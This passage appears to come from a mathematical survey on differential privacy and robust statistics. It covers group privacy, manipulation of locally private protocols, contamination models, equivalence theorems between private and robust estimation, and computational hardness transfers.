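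Steinke and Ullman give a mechanism with explicit constants for publishing d averages to within α, where each person contributes d entries of +1 or −1. It adds noise whose density depends only on its largest coordinate. With 4d/(αε) people, the mechanism is ε-private and fails with probability at most (2e)^(−d). For d = 100 and α = ε = 0.1, this gives 40,000 people and a failure probability of at most about 10^−73. The theorem then allows 1,647 of those people, about 4 per cent, to be corrupted while keeping the failure probability at or below 1 per cent.

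For estimating a mean with only s non-zero coordinates, Georgiev and Hopkins give a sum-of-squares algorithm that needs about (s² + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) records, ignoring other logarithms, and a much faster one that needs s² · ln(1/β)/(α²ε). Dividing ln(1/β)/ε by the sample size gives the fraction of corrupted records each algorithm tolerates. As β shrinks, this fraction approaches α² for the first algorithm but stays at α²/s² for the second. With s = 20, the faster algorithm's guaranteed fraction is 400 times smaller than the slower one's limit. Their proof for the slower algorithm requires s to be at least d^0.4.

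Under approximate privacy, δ must be tiny too, and how much a smaller δ hurts also varies between mechanisms. It does little harm to the depth-based mechanism of Brown, Gaboardi and colleagues. In the running example, lowering δ from 0.000001 to 4 × 10^−47 raises the mechanism's test threshold from 262 records to about 2,100. A normal sample still passes the test easily, because it is more than 19,000 replacements away from any unsafe dataset.

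### Checking a claimed guarantee

The guarantee above covers 92 corrupted records, so if one person can contribute 100 records, it does not cover even one dishonest person. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* protects everything a person contributes, so its version of the theorem is stated in terms of corrupted people. The number of records covered also depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* calls two datasets neighbours if one has an extra record, so replacing a record counts as two changes and the same ε and β cover 46 replaced records.

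When δ > 0, a quick upper limit on k is ln(1 + t(e^ε − 1)/δ)/ε, where t is the tolerated failure probability. In the running example, δ = 1/n = 0.00001, so the limit is 46 records. The limit also applies to private training of neural networks, which uses δ > 0 too.

Many accuracy results bound only the average error, or hold with probability two thirds, so they imply little about robustness to corruption. With a β of one third, the bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 after 11 changed records. The stated β must include the chance of an unlucky sample as well as the algorithm's noise.

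A reader also needs to know which outputs count as good. For example, take propose-test-release for the median, with b = 0.005 and ε = 0.1 for the test. A normal sample is about 200 replacements from failing the test and the threshold is 138, so the algorithm returns "No Reply" about once in a thousand runs. An adversary who replaces 62 records to open a gap beside the median raises that rate to one half, which matches e^6.2 × 0.001. Whether those 62 records break the estimator depends on whether "No Reply" counts as a good output.

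Finally, the chain runs through corrupted datasets, so privacy has to hold on those as well as on typical samples. For example, Avella-Medina's noise formula has no privacy proof for Huber's estimator, so it gives no robustness guarantee this way. Software can also fail to provide the privacy it claims. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes common ways this happens.

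### Forged messages under local privacy

So far a trusted curator has held the raw data. In local differential privacy, each person instead randomises their own record and sends only the result, and the guarantee limits how much that message can depend on the record. Google and Apple have both deployed such systems.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) show in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that locally private systems are easy to manipulate. Their basic example is randomised response. Each of 100,000 people holds +1 for yes or −1 for no, reports it truthfully with probability 0.525, and otherwise reports the opposite. This gives ε of about 0.1, since 0.525/0.475 is about e^0.1. The expected average report is 0.05 times the true average, so the collector multiplies the reported average by 20. With honest users, the estimated share of yes answers has a standard error of about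 3 percentage points.

If an attacker controls 1,000 of these people and has them all send +1, the collector multiplies the forged messages by 20 too, so the estimated share rises by about 10 points. If the same people lied about their answers but still ran the randomiser, the share would rise by at most 1 point. Halving ε doubles the effect of forging messages and leaves the effect of lying unchanged, so stronger privacy helps the attacker.

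The private-to-robust theorem does not cover forged messages, because it concerns changed records and a forged message never passes through the randomiser. For changed records, the local model is unusually stable. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that changing k people's inputs gives a privacy parameter of about kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) instead of kε, because the privacy losses of separate randomisers partly cancel. For 1,000 people at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 22 instead of 100.

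Cheu and colleagues prove that no cleverer protocol avoids the problem, as long as it is non-interactive, meaning that nobody's randomiser depends on other people's messages. If an attacker controls m of n users, the error in estimating a share is at least of order

1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

Privacy makes each message almost independent of the record behind it. A large change in the population therefore changes the distribution of messages only slightly, so the collector has to react strongly to slight changes, including those an attacker makes.

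The attack is worse when the choice is among d words. The table gives the bounds without constants and logarithms. Lying about inputs adds an error of only about m/n in each case.

| Quantity estimated | Error with honest users | Added by m forging users | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, total error over d words | d/(ε√n) | m√d/(εn) | ε/√d |
| Word frequencies, largest single error | 1/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε |
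| Average of d-dimensional gradients | √d/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε |

With a million users, 100 words and ε = 1, the total error is about 0.1 if all users are honest. If 1 per cent of them forge their messages, they add another 0.1, compared with 0.01 if they only lie about their data.

Cheu and colleagues also found that protocols with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how far an attacker can move their results. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) traces part of this difference to the range of allowed messages. The collector can reject a message outside that range, but Laplace noise allows any number, so it is a poor choice. Attackers can also target rankings, and *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) works out how to divide fake users among items to change one. Cheu and colleagues suggest having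 devices prove that they ran the randomiser correctly, or using cryptography to imitate a trusted curator, which restores much of the resistance to manipulation.

### Corruption before the randomiser

If the corruption happens before randomisation, privacy and robustness get along much better. Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, assume that a fraction η of people have records from an arbitrary distribution but that everyone runs the randomiser honestly. Let ω(η) be the largest gap between the parameters of two permitted distributions whose total variation distance is at most η/(1 − η). Contamination can make two such distributions look identical. Li and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected error is at least

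max{error that local privacy alone forces, ω(η)/4}.

The second term does not contain ε, because no randomiser can separate two populations that are indistinguishable in the raw data. For estimating a mean, a median or a density, there are procedures that match this bound up to constants. In the running example, with constants ignored, local privacy at ε = 0.1 adds an error of 0.03 and 1 per cent contamination adds 0.01, so the total is of order 0.03. Forged messages from the same 1 per cent would add 0.1.

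Unlike the central model with approximate privacy, the local model needs a known range for the mean. Li and colleagues note that without one, the error does not shrink to zero even when all the data are clean.

Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, cover the ground between a single curator and none. Each of K servers holds n records and publishes only ε-private summaries, and each server's whole batch is corrupt with probability η. For normal data with variance 1 and a mean known to within 1, the best possible mean squared error is of order

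max{1/(nK), 1/(n²Kε²), η²/n},

up to logarithms, provided η is small and there are enough servers. Again no term contains both ε and η. With the 100,000 records spread over 100 servers and ε = 0.1, the square roots of the first two terms are 0.003 and 0.001. If 10 per cent of the servers are corrupt, the third is also 0.003, although the same share of individually corrupted records would cost about 0.1. An honest server's average is usually within about 1/√n of the truth, so a corrupt server can do little damage without standing out.

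Group privacy is too weak to give this result. The guarantee protects one record, but corrupting a single server changes 1,000 at once, which can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^100 without violating the guarantee. The robustness comes from the estimator, which first locates the mean by a noisy vote among half the servers and then clips the other servers' averages to a window around that location. A server's vote changes gradually as its average moves, so one record has little effect on it.

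The separation fails when the servers differ in size or privacy budget. The group of servers that is best for privacy may not be the best against contamination, and the combined error can then exceed both the error from privacy alone and the error from contamination alone. The separation also depends on corrupt servers adding their noise honestly. Earlier work found that when attackers alter batches after the noise is added, the error has an unavoidable term that depends on both ε and η.

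## Checking when the two problems have the same error rate

The inverse-sensitivity mechanism turns a robust estimator into a private one, and group privacy turns a private estimator into a robust one. By applying both, we can compare the smallest errors achievable in the two problems without starting from a particular algorithm. Let α_priv(ε, β) be the smallest error that an ε-private estimator can guarantee, with failure probability β, for every distribution in some family. Let α_rob(η, β) be the corresponding error for estimators that need not be private, when an adversary replaces a fraction η of the records.

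### The theorem for a single bounded number

Asi and colleagues prove that these errors match when the parameter is one number between −1 and 1. Their theorem assumes that ε is much larger than ln(n)/n, that the robust error varies continuously with β, and that even on clean data no estimator has an error below n^(−c), for some constant c. Then there are constants c₁ and c₂ for which

α_priv(ε, n^(−c₁)) = Θ(α_rob(η, n^(−c₂))), with η of order ln(n)/(nε).

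The symbol Θ means that each side is at most a constant times the other. In the running example, ln(n)/ε is about 115 records.

The logarithm appears because the two conversions cover different numbers of records. If the failure probability may grow only by a constant factor, group privacy covers about 1/ε records, here ten. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism needs an estimator that tolerates about (2/ε)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)) corrupted records, here several hundred. If the failure probability starts at a power of 1/n, group privacy can cover about ln(n)/ε records, and the two counts then agree up to a constant.

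The published proof has a slip at this point. It uses the same corrupted fraction in both conversions, and group privacy over that many records pushes the bound on the failure probability above 1, where it guarantees nothing. Using a smaller fraction for group privacy gives a sound two-sided bound:

α_rob(c₁ ln(n)/(2nε), n^(−c₁/2)) ≤ α_priv(ε, n^(−c₁)) ≤ 4 · α_rob(2(c + c₁) ln(2n)/(nε), n^(−c₁)/2).

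The larger fraction is more than four times the smaller one. The bound amounts to the published theorem whenever the robust errors at the two fractions differ by at most a constant factor, as they do when estimating the mean of a normal distribution.

With ε = 0.1, a private failure probability of 0.000001 and μ between −100 and 100, the lower bound for the 100,000 draws uses 92 corrupted records and the upper bound uses about 500. With 92 corrupted records, the best robust error is roughly 0.01, with a 1 per cent chance of failure. With 500, the median's error is at most about 0.03, which the factor of 4 raises to 0.13. The best private error therefore lies between about 0.01 and 0.13, and the private median achieves 0.02.

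### An optimal private algorithm as the robust one

Asi and colleagues also prove that, for some robust estimator, the inverse-sensitivity mechanism achieves the best possible private error in one dimension. Their proof uses an optimal private algorithm as the robust estimator. Group privacy makes that algorithm robust, so the mechanism can take it as input and return a second private algorithm whose error is larger by at most a constant factor.

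The argument is valid, but it doesn't help us construct an optimal private algorithm because it requires already having one. It shows only that the mechanism does not prevent optimality in one dimension. To conclude that every optimal robust estimator converts into a near-optimal private one, we also need the robust error to change little between the two fractions in the bound above.

The round trip also increases the error. In the running example, the mechanism's input must withstand about 300 corrupted records with a 1 per cent failure probability if the converted estimator is to fail no more than about 2 per cent of the time. Under group privacy, changing 300 records can multiply the failure probability by e^30, so the private algorithm at the start may fail only about once in 10^15 runs. At that failure rate, sampling error alone raises its error bound to about 0.025, compared with 0.008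 at a 1 per cent failure rate. Fixing the algorithm's randomness, which the mechanism requires, then doubles the error.

The theorem compares the hardest distributions in a family. Asi, Duchi and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Instance-Optimal Mechanisms for Private Statistical Estimation*, compare the problems one distribution at a time, again for a single number. They measure the distance between distributions P and Q by

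D_ε(P, Q) = ∫ (P(x) − Q(x)) · [ln(P(x)/Q(x))] dx,

with the logarithm in brackets clipped to the range from −ε to ε. The best private error at P is, up to logarithmic factors, the largest change in the parameter between P and any distribution in the family within D_ε distance of order 1/n. Replacing ε by 1/(nη) in the same formula gives the best robust error at corruption η. A simpler formula, which adds a sampling term and a total variation term, can be too small. In one of their examples, with constants ignored, it gives 0.01 at ε = 0.1 and n = 100,000, while the correct rate is 0.03.

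### Testing between two distributions

The logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is the evidence that a record x provides for P over Q, so clipping it limits how much any one record can contribute. Peter Huber used clipping in 1965 to build optimal robust tests between two known distributions. Such a test has only two possible answers, so there is no range to search and the ln(n) factor disappears. A corrupted fraction η then corresponds to ε = 1/(nη), up to constants.

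Even so, Vallinayagam and colleagues use an example from earlier work on privacy to show that those constants can matter a great deal. In the example, p gives three outcomes the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2. With the example's parameter set to 0.01, q gives them the probabilities 0.002, 0.509 and 0.489. A single occurrence of the first outcome rules out p, so about 1,000 records are enough to tell p from q. But an adversary who can replace 0.2 per cent of the records can remove every such occurrence. The only remaining evidence is then the small difference in how often the other two outcomes occur, which takes about 10,000 records to detect.

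The table shows how many records a private test needs in this example, without constants, and the corrupted fraction that corresponds to each case.

| ε | Records needed, n | Corrupted fraction, 1/(nε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.3 | 3,300 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1 per cent |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 records, the achievable ε falls in inverse proportion to n, so nε stays the same and the test becomes no more robust. At 10,000 records, the achievable ε drops abruptly from 0.1 to 0.01, and the corrupted fraction the test can tolerate rises tenfold. A robust test therefore needs 1,000 records for corruption below about 0.1 per cent and 10,000 for corruption between that and 1 per cent, and it cannot work much beyond 1 per cent. The sample size for a private test never jumps like this, because halving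 ε at most doubles it, up to constants.

At 5,000 records, two fractions that differ by a factor of five can fall on opposite sides of the jump. A robust test then exists at one fraction but not the other, although both are of order 1/(nε).

The two conversions lose constant factors, so they can only reveal jumps where η grows by a large constant factor. Vallinayagam and colleagues found jumps at smaller increases by analysing the tests directly. When the adversary corrupts the distribution rather than the drawn sample, an increase of order η^1.5 can be enough to cause a jump, but one of order η² never is. They leave open what happens between those two orders. So no general procedure can turn a test that withstands η into one that withstands 1.01η using only a constant factor more records, although random subsampling does the equivalent for privacy.

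### The factor of d

With d unknown coordinates, the inverse-sensitivity mechanism needs an estimator that withstands a corrupted fraction of about d/(nε), ignoring logarithms. Group privacy, at an ordinary failure probability, still covers only about 1/(nε). The two-sided bound becomes

α_rob(1/(nε)) ≲ α_priv(ε) ≲ α_rob(d/(nε)),

and the fractions at its two ends differ by a factor of order d.

With 100,000 records in 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, sampling error is about 0.1 if the holder knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Corruption adds about √η to the robust error, which is 0.01 at the lower end of the range for η and 0.32 at the upper end. Hopkins and colleagues note that the conversion gives optimal purely private estimators for this problem, so the upper end is the right one. Asi and colleagues point out that a smaller dependence on d in general would contradict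 known lower bounds for several such problems. They leave open which high-dimensional problems have optimal black-box conversions.

The lower end improves if the private estimator fails with probability e^(−d), since group privacy then covers about d/ε records and the two ends agree again up to logarithms. So in high dimensions the equivalence holds between estimators that both fail with exponentially small probability. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* uses this translation for distributions over k outcomes, with e^(−k) as the failure probability and k/(nε) as the fraction of corrupted people. The same paper shows another way a conversion can lose accuracy. Its robust estimator is so accurate that it needs about k people even without corruption or privacy, and the converted estimator also needs them, even when the data holder would accept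 a larger error. Avoiding this requirement would take a robust guarantee designed for the larger error.

### Measuring error coordinate by coordinate

The upper end can also be too pessimistic, as it is for estimating a normal mean with identity covariance to within α in every coordinate. The table compares the sample sizes from Hopkins and colleagues' black-box theorem and their refined analysis for d = 10,000, α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and R = 100, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

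| Purpose | Black-box bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | ln(d)/α² = 92,000 | ln(d)/α² = 92,000 |
| Privacy | d/(αε) = 10,000,000 | d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε) = 315,000 |
| Known range | d ln(R)/ε = 460,000 | d ln(R)/ε = 460,000 |

(The formal statement of the refined bound prints its sampling term as ln(d)/(αε²), apparently a misprint, since the proof uses ln(d)/α².)

Both analyses bound the ratio of the volume of candidates that score ηn to the volume of those that score 0, and the logarithm of this ratio has to stay below about εηn. The black-box proof uses only the fact that the robust estimator's error in each coordinate is at most about η when η is near α, so it places the candidates that score ηn in a cube up to twice as wide as the cube of those that score 0. In 10,000 dimensions, doubling the width multiplies the volume by 2^10,000, whose logarithm is about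 6,900.

An adversary with 1 per cent of the records cannot reach most of that larger cube. Moving all 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 moves the mean by a Euclidean distance of 1, and normal distributions that far apart differ in about 38 per cent of their mass. The refined analysis therefore uses an estimator whose output moves under corruption by at most about η in each coordinate and at most about η + √(ηd/n) in Euclidean distance. The zero-scoring region becomes the part of the cube inside a ball of radius about α√d, which is 1 here. That region still contains at least half the ball's volume. With the refined sample size of about 870,000 records, 1 per cent corruption extends the radius from 1 to about 1.02. Since 1.02^10,000 is about e^200, the logarithm of the volume ratio falls from 6,900 to roughly 200.

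The packing argument that gave the dependence on R also shows that the √d/(αε) term is necessary. The corners of a cube of half-width slightly more than α give 2^d possible means, and an accurate estimator must tell them apart. Samples from a corner and from the centre can be drawn so that they differ in only about a 0.4α√d fraction of their records, so group privacy requires n to be at least of order √d/(αε).

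### Accuracy under corruption and movement under corruption

The refined analysis relied on how far corruption moves an estimate from its value on the clean sample. As with the median, a robustness guarantee limits that movement only loosely. For a normal mean with 1,000 coordinates and 100,000 records, the estimates from the clean and corrupted samples may each be about 0.1 from the truth, so the guarantee allows them to differ by about 0.2 even if only ten records change.

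Iverson and colleagues call the typical size of this movement the empirical sensitivity. It is the root mean square, over the draw of a clean sample X, of the largest distance between the estimate on X and the estimate on any dataset that differs from X in at most ηn records. An accurate estimator with low empirical sensitivity is robust, since its estimate on corrupted data stays close to an accurate one. But a robust estimator need not have low empirical sensitivity, because its estimate could jump around within 0.1 of the truth whenever one record changes and still meet the robustness guarantee.

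They prove that any estimator of a normal mean whose mean squared error is of the optimal order d/n has an empirical sensitivity of at least order

η + √(ηd/n)

for some value of the mean. Robustness bounds might have suggested that η alone was achievable. With ten changed records in the example, η is 0.0001 and the second term is 0.001. The second term is the larger one whenever d exceeds the number of changed records.

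The η term arises because an adversary can make a sample with mean μ look like one whose mean has shifted by about η, and an accurate estimator must shift its estimate to match. When the adversary can change more than about ln(n) records, this follows from a coupling argument, because samples from two normal distributions whose means differ by η can be coupled to agree on all but ηn records. When the adversary can change fewer than about √n records, the proof moves ηn random records by a small constant. No test can reliably distinguish this from a much smaller shift of every record.

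The other term arises even without a malicious adversary. An estimator with squared error of order d/n must have variance of about that order for at least some μ. Divide the records into 1/η blocks and replace one block with fresh clean draws. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the estimator's variance is at most half the sum, over the blocks, of the average squared change that such a replacement causes. Replacing at least one of the blocks must therefore cause an average squared change of order ηd/n.

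This lower bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. A slightly modified version of the estimator from *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* finds the nearest dataset that looks like a clean normal sample and outputs its mean. On clean data it returns the sample mean, and corruption changes its output by at most the bound above, up to logarithmic factors. Finding that dataset takes too long in practice. With a polynomial-time version, the output changes by about η + √(η√(d/n)), or 0.003 in the example. It is an open question whether a fast and accurate estimator can do better.

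The same expression, η + √(ηd/n), appeared in the coordinate-by-coordinate problem, where its second term produced the d^(2/3) term. An estimator with optimal Euclidean error cannot remove the d^(2/3) term by moving less. Any further improvement would have to come from the shape of the region that the adversary can reach, or from an estimator that is less accurate in Euclidean distance. For Euclidean error, the second term does not worsen the rate, because at the fraction the conversion uses, η = d/(nε), it is smaller than η whenever ε is below 1.

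### A checklist for claims of equivalence

A reader who meets the claim that private and robust estimation are equivalent for some problem can check five things.

- Dimension. The corrupted fraction that corresponds to ε grows with the number of unknown parameters, so a one-dimensional equivalence need not carry over to d dimensions.
- Norm. Find out whether an adversary can reach most of the ball that the error bound describes. If it cannot, as with error measured coordinate by coordinate, the private problem is easier than the robust error rate suggests.
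- Failure probability. Results for an ordinary success rate and for a polynomially small failure rate correspond to different fractions. For 100,000 records with variance at most 1 and ε = 0.1, ten corrupted records cost an error of about 0.01 and 115 cost about 0.034.
- Range. If R grows faster than any power of n, the ln(n) in the one-dimensional theorem must become ln(R). Approximate privacy removes R but introduces δ, which has no counterpart in the definition of robustness.
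- Running time. The theorems allow estimators of any running time, so a fast robust estimator with the matching error does not imply that a fast private one exists.

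## Carrying hardness results from robust to private estimation

Group privacy makes a private algorithm robust without any change, so its running time stays the same. A fast robust estimator, however, need not lead to a fast private one. If no fast algorithm can be robust enough, then none can be private and reliable enough either. Georgiev and Hopkins used this reasoning to derive limits on private estimation from limits on robust estimation.

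### How a limit transfers

1. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm is ε-private, uses n records, and has error at most α except with probability β.
2. By the private-to-robust theorem, the same algorithm still has error α, with a somewhat larger failure probability, when an adversary replaces a fraction η of the records, where η is of order ln(1/β)/(εn).
3. Take a known limit on polynomial-time algorithms that tolerate a fraction η, such as the smallest error they can reach or the fewest records they can use.
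4. Substitute ln(1/β)/(εn) for η and solve for n. An algorithm with fewer records would break the limit, so it cannot exist.

If the limit in step 3 holds for algorithms of any running time, so does the conclusion.

By group privacy over all n records, an ε-private estimator that must give different answers for different populations cannot have a failure probability much below e^(−εn). To fail with probability at most β, it therefore needs about ln(1/β)/ε records, however long it runs. A lower bound transferred from robust estimation shows an information-computation gap only if it exceeds the number of records that an algorithm with unlimited time needs, which is itself at least about ln(1/β)/ε.

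### The extra factor for normal means

For a normal mean with identity covariance in d dimensions, an estimator with unlimited time can keep its error to order η under corruption. The fast filter reaches about η√ln(1/η). Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart gave evidence in 2017 that fast algorithms cannot do better. They studied statistical-query algorithms, which cannot access individual records but can submit a function and receive its population average, to within some tolerance. The adversary makes the data exactly standard normal in every direction perpendicular to a secret one, and matches the low moments of the standard normal along the secret direction. A query then reveals something only if it lines up with the secret direction, and in high dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

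Georgiev and Hopkins extend this limit to all algorithms as a conjecture. It states that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n, d and 1/η reaches an error of η · (ln(1/η))^(1/2 − c), for any constant c > 0, unless η is almost exponentially small in d. A fast private algorithm with error α must then satisfy, roughly,

α ≥ η√ln(1/η), with η = ln(1/β)/(εn).

Solving for n gives n ≥ (ln(1/β)/(αε)) · √ln(1/η). Since η is smaller than α, ln(1/η) is at least ln(1/α), and so

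n ≥ (ln(1/β)/(αε)) · √ln(1/α),

up to constants and a slightly smaller exponent. With β = e^(−d), an estimator with unlimited time needs a privacy term of only d/(αε), so the gap is a factor of √ln(1/α).

That factor is small, 2.1 at α = 0.01 and 3.7 at α = 0.000001, and the unknown constants could easily be larger. It also matters only under very strict privacy, because sampling error requires d/α² records, which exceeds the fast algorithm's privacy term unless ε is below α√ln(1/α), or 0.02 when α is 0.01. The polynomial-time algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues has a privacy term of d/(αε) up to logarithmic factors, so if the conjecture is true, nobody can improve that term by more than such factors.

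### Sparse means

Larger gaps appear when only s of the d coordinates of μ are non-zero. Without privacy or corruption, about s ln d records are enough, and simple thresholding finds the answer quickly. With corruption, an adversary can shift the mean along an s-sparse direction, which raises the variance along it by a constant. That variance is spread over s² entries of the covariance matrix, about 1/s in each, while sampling noise in an entry is about 1/√n. A fast algorithm that inspects the entries one by one can detect this change only when n exceeds s². Searching every sparse direction would need only about s ln d records, but there are too many directions to search quickly.

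Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed in 2020 that fast robust algorithms need about s² records, assuming the secret-leakage version of the planted clique conjecture. The planted clique problem starts with a random graph on N vertices, where each pair is joined with probability one half. K of the vertices are then all joined to each other, and the task is to find them. Exhaustive search can do this once K is somewhat above 2 log₂ N, while the known fast algorithms need K of order √N. In the secret-leakage version, the solver also learns something about where the K vertices lie, for example that there is one in each of K given groups, and the conjecture is that the problem stays hard for fast algorithms.

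Under this assumption, Georgiev and Hopkins prove that a fast ε-private algorithm needs at least about

[(s²/α²) · (ln(1/β)/(αε))²]^(1/3)

records, ignoring logarithms, if s is well below √d and β is at most 2^(−ε√n). The table shows what this means for fixed α and ε, again without constants and logarithms. The last column is for their sum-of-squares algorithm.

| ln(1/β) | Records any algorithm needs | Proved minimum for fast algorithms | Sum-of-squares algorithm |
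|---|---|---|---|
| √s | s | s | s² |
| s | s | s^(4/3) | s² |
| s^1.5 | s^1.5 | s^(5/3) | s² |
| s² | s² | s² | s² |

The minimum reaches s² only in the last row, where every private algorithm needs s² records because of the lower bound ln(1/β)/ε. The widest proved gap is between s^(4/3) and s. The gap between s² and s ln d is therefore proved for robust estimation, under the assumption, but only conjectured for private estimation. Georgiev and Hopkins conjecture that fast private algorithms need s²/α² + ln(1/β)/(αε) records at every failure probability.

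If they are right, their sum-of-squares algorithm is close to optimal in every row when α and ε are not too small. It starts at the origin and moves towards μ in about ln d rounds. In each round, the exponential mechanism draws a direction, favouring those along which most records lie far from the current guess. The algorithm takes a step in that direction and keeps only the s largest coordinates of the new guess. If the mechanism drew only sparse directions, it would need about s ln d records but take exponential time. To run in polynomial time, it draws from a convex set, which contains the vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most about √s and is thickened by a small ball.

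Ignoring logarithms, useful directions make up at least a fraction e^(−d/√s − s²) of that set, and the number of records must grow with the size of the exponent. The s² term dominates when s is at least d^0.4, which explains the algorithm's main restriction. For d = 10,000, that threshold is about 40, and the lower bound needs s well below 100, so the two results apply together only in a narrow range. Georgiev and Hopkins think a better algorithm might remove the restriction.

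### Parities and covariance tests

For some problems the limit depends on weaker assumptions, or on none. In parity learning, each example is a string of d bits, and its label records whether the number of ones within a secret subset of positions is odd or even. The learner has to find a parity function that agrees with all but a fraction α of the labels. The best known fast private learner uses about d ln(1/β)/(αε) examples, while (d + ln(1/β))/(αε) examples are enough for a private learner with unlimited computing time. At d = 1,000, α = ε = 0.1 and β = e^(−1,000), the fast learner uses about 100 million examples, and 200,000 are enough for the unlimited one.

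Georgiev and Hopkins prove that no fast learner can succeed with a constant multiple of ln(1/β)/(αε) examples unless RP = NP, meaning that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP. If such a learner existed, group privacy would make it robust to wrong labels on a fraction of order α of the examples. It could then be applied to a system of linear equations over bits in which some assignment satisfies all but a small share. Each equation becomes an example, and the assignment becomes a parity function that gets nearly all the labels right. The robust learner would find a parity function that is almost as good, which gives an assignment satisfying nearly all the equations. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard even to distinguish such systems from ones in which no assignment satisfies much more than half the equations.

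This proof can use NP-hardness because the learner must succeed for every distribution of examples, including the one built from the equations. Estimators of a normal mean only have to work on normal data, so hardness results for them rely on conjectures about random instances. The parity result rules out a learner that loses only a constant factor, but not one that loses a factor of ln d instead of d.

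Covariance testing needs no computational assumption. The test has to decide whether normal data have identity covariance or one at least 1/2 away, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries of the difference. Order d records are enough on clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane proved in 2021 that any test that tolerates a constant corrupted fraction needs order d², about as many as estimating the whole matrix. Georgiev and Hopkins conclude that for every constant C there is a C′ such that an ε-private test needs at least about

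min{C ln(1/β)/ε, C′d²}

records. Privacy alone already forces ln(1/β)/ε, so the new information is that a test using far fewer than d² records cannot come within a constant factor of that floor. It does not prevent a private test with a 1 per cent failure rate from using far fewer than d² records.

### Private Bayesian estimation

In estimates of a normal mean μ, sampling error masks most of the error that privacy adds. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* isolates the added error by measuring distance from the posterior mean instead of from μ. If μ comes from a known normal prior centred at zero, the posterior mean is the best estimate of μ, and it equals the sample mean shrunk towards zero by a known factor. Without privacy, it can be computed exactly, so any distance between it and the private estimate is due to privacy.

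When the prior's standard deviation is about 1/√n in each direction and β = e^(−d), the distance is of order d/(εn) with unlimited computing time. The paper's polynomial-time algorithm adds a term of order d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2)n^(3/4)). With 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 records and ε = 1, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The posterior mean is typically 0.07 from μ, so privacy raises the total error by about 1 per cent with unlimited computing time and by about 15 per cent in polynomial time.

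The paper argues that no fast algorithm can avoid the extra term, based on the problem of telling two cases apart. In the first, all the records are standard normal. In the second, a fraction η are shifted along a secret direction, and the rest are shifted slightly the other way so that the overall mean stays at zero. A robust estimator of the clean records' average could be used to tell the cases apart by comparing its output with the plain average of all the records. In the second case, the estimator would return the slightly shifted average of the majority, while the plain average would stay near zero.

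Polynomials of low degree in the data cannot tell the two cases apart unless n is at least of order dη²/α⁴. According to the low-degree heuristic, no fast algorithm can either. For a private estimator with β = e^(−d), η is of order d/(εn). Substituting it gives

n ≥ d/(α^(4/3) ε^(2/3)),

which matches the polynomial-time algorithm up to logarithms. An estimator with unlimited time needs d/(αε), so here the gap is a factor of (ε/α)^(1/3), which grows as privacy weakens. The paper proves a similar bound for Bayesian linear regression.

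### Many records from each person

*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* applies the argument to a setting in which each of n people holds m draws from an unknown distribution over k outcomes, and privacy protects all of a person's draws together. If a fraction η of the people are corrupt, the best possible error in total variation distance is of order η/√m. The paper's fast robust algorithm reaches η√(ln(1/η)/m). The paper also proves that, when m is at least ln(1/η), a statistical-query algorithm with a uniformly smaller order of error than this would need either extremely precise queries or a number of queries exponential in √k.

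If that limit holds for all fast algorithms, a private one with β = e^(−k) needs a privacy term of about

k√ln(1/(α√m))/(α√m ε),

provided α√m is small. The paper's own private algorithm matches this, including the square root of the logarithm. For 1,000 outcomes, 100 draws each, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the predicted term is about 150,000 people, against 100,000 with unlimited time. The prediction also covers approximate privacy if δ is below about εe^(−Ck) for a large constant C.

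### Ordinary failure rates and easy robust problems

All these gaps depend on failure probabilities so small that few users would ask for them. In the normal-mean problem with d = 1,000 and α = ε = 0.01, the transferred bound is about 21 million records at β = e^(−1,000). At β = 0.01 it is about 99,000, far below the 10 million that sampling error alone requires. The Bayesian mean bound is proportional to the smaller of d and ln(1/β), so in 1,000 dimensions it falls by a factor of about 200 when β rises from e^(−1,000) to 0.01. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* leaves open whether a better fast algorithm exists at failure rates like 0.01, and whether a matching limit holds under approximate privacy.

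Some private algorithms for regression with an unknown covariance avoid the limit. The 2024 method by Gavin Brown and co-authors needs about d records instead of d². It uses approximate privacy and has an ordinary failure rate, so group privacy doesn't make it robust when a constant fraction of the data is corrupted.

The argument also gives no hardness result where robust estimation is easy. The median of one-dimensional data can be found by sorting and has error of order η under corruption, so the argument implies no computational limit on privately estimating a single number. The same is true of discrete distributions when each person holds a single draw, because the observed frequencies have error of order η without any correction. Private tasks can still be intractable for other reasons, and earlier work showed this for some of them, mostly the generation of synthetic data, under cryptographic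 assumptions. Those proofs concern specially built datasets and do not apply to typical samples from a population.

### The assumptions in December 2026

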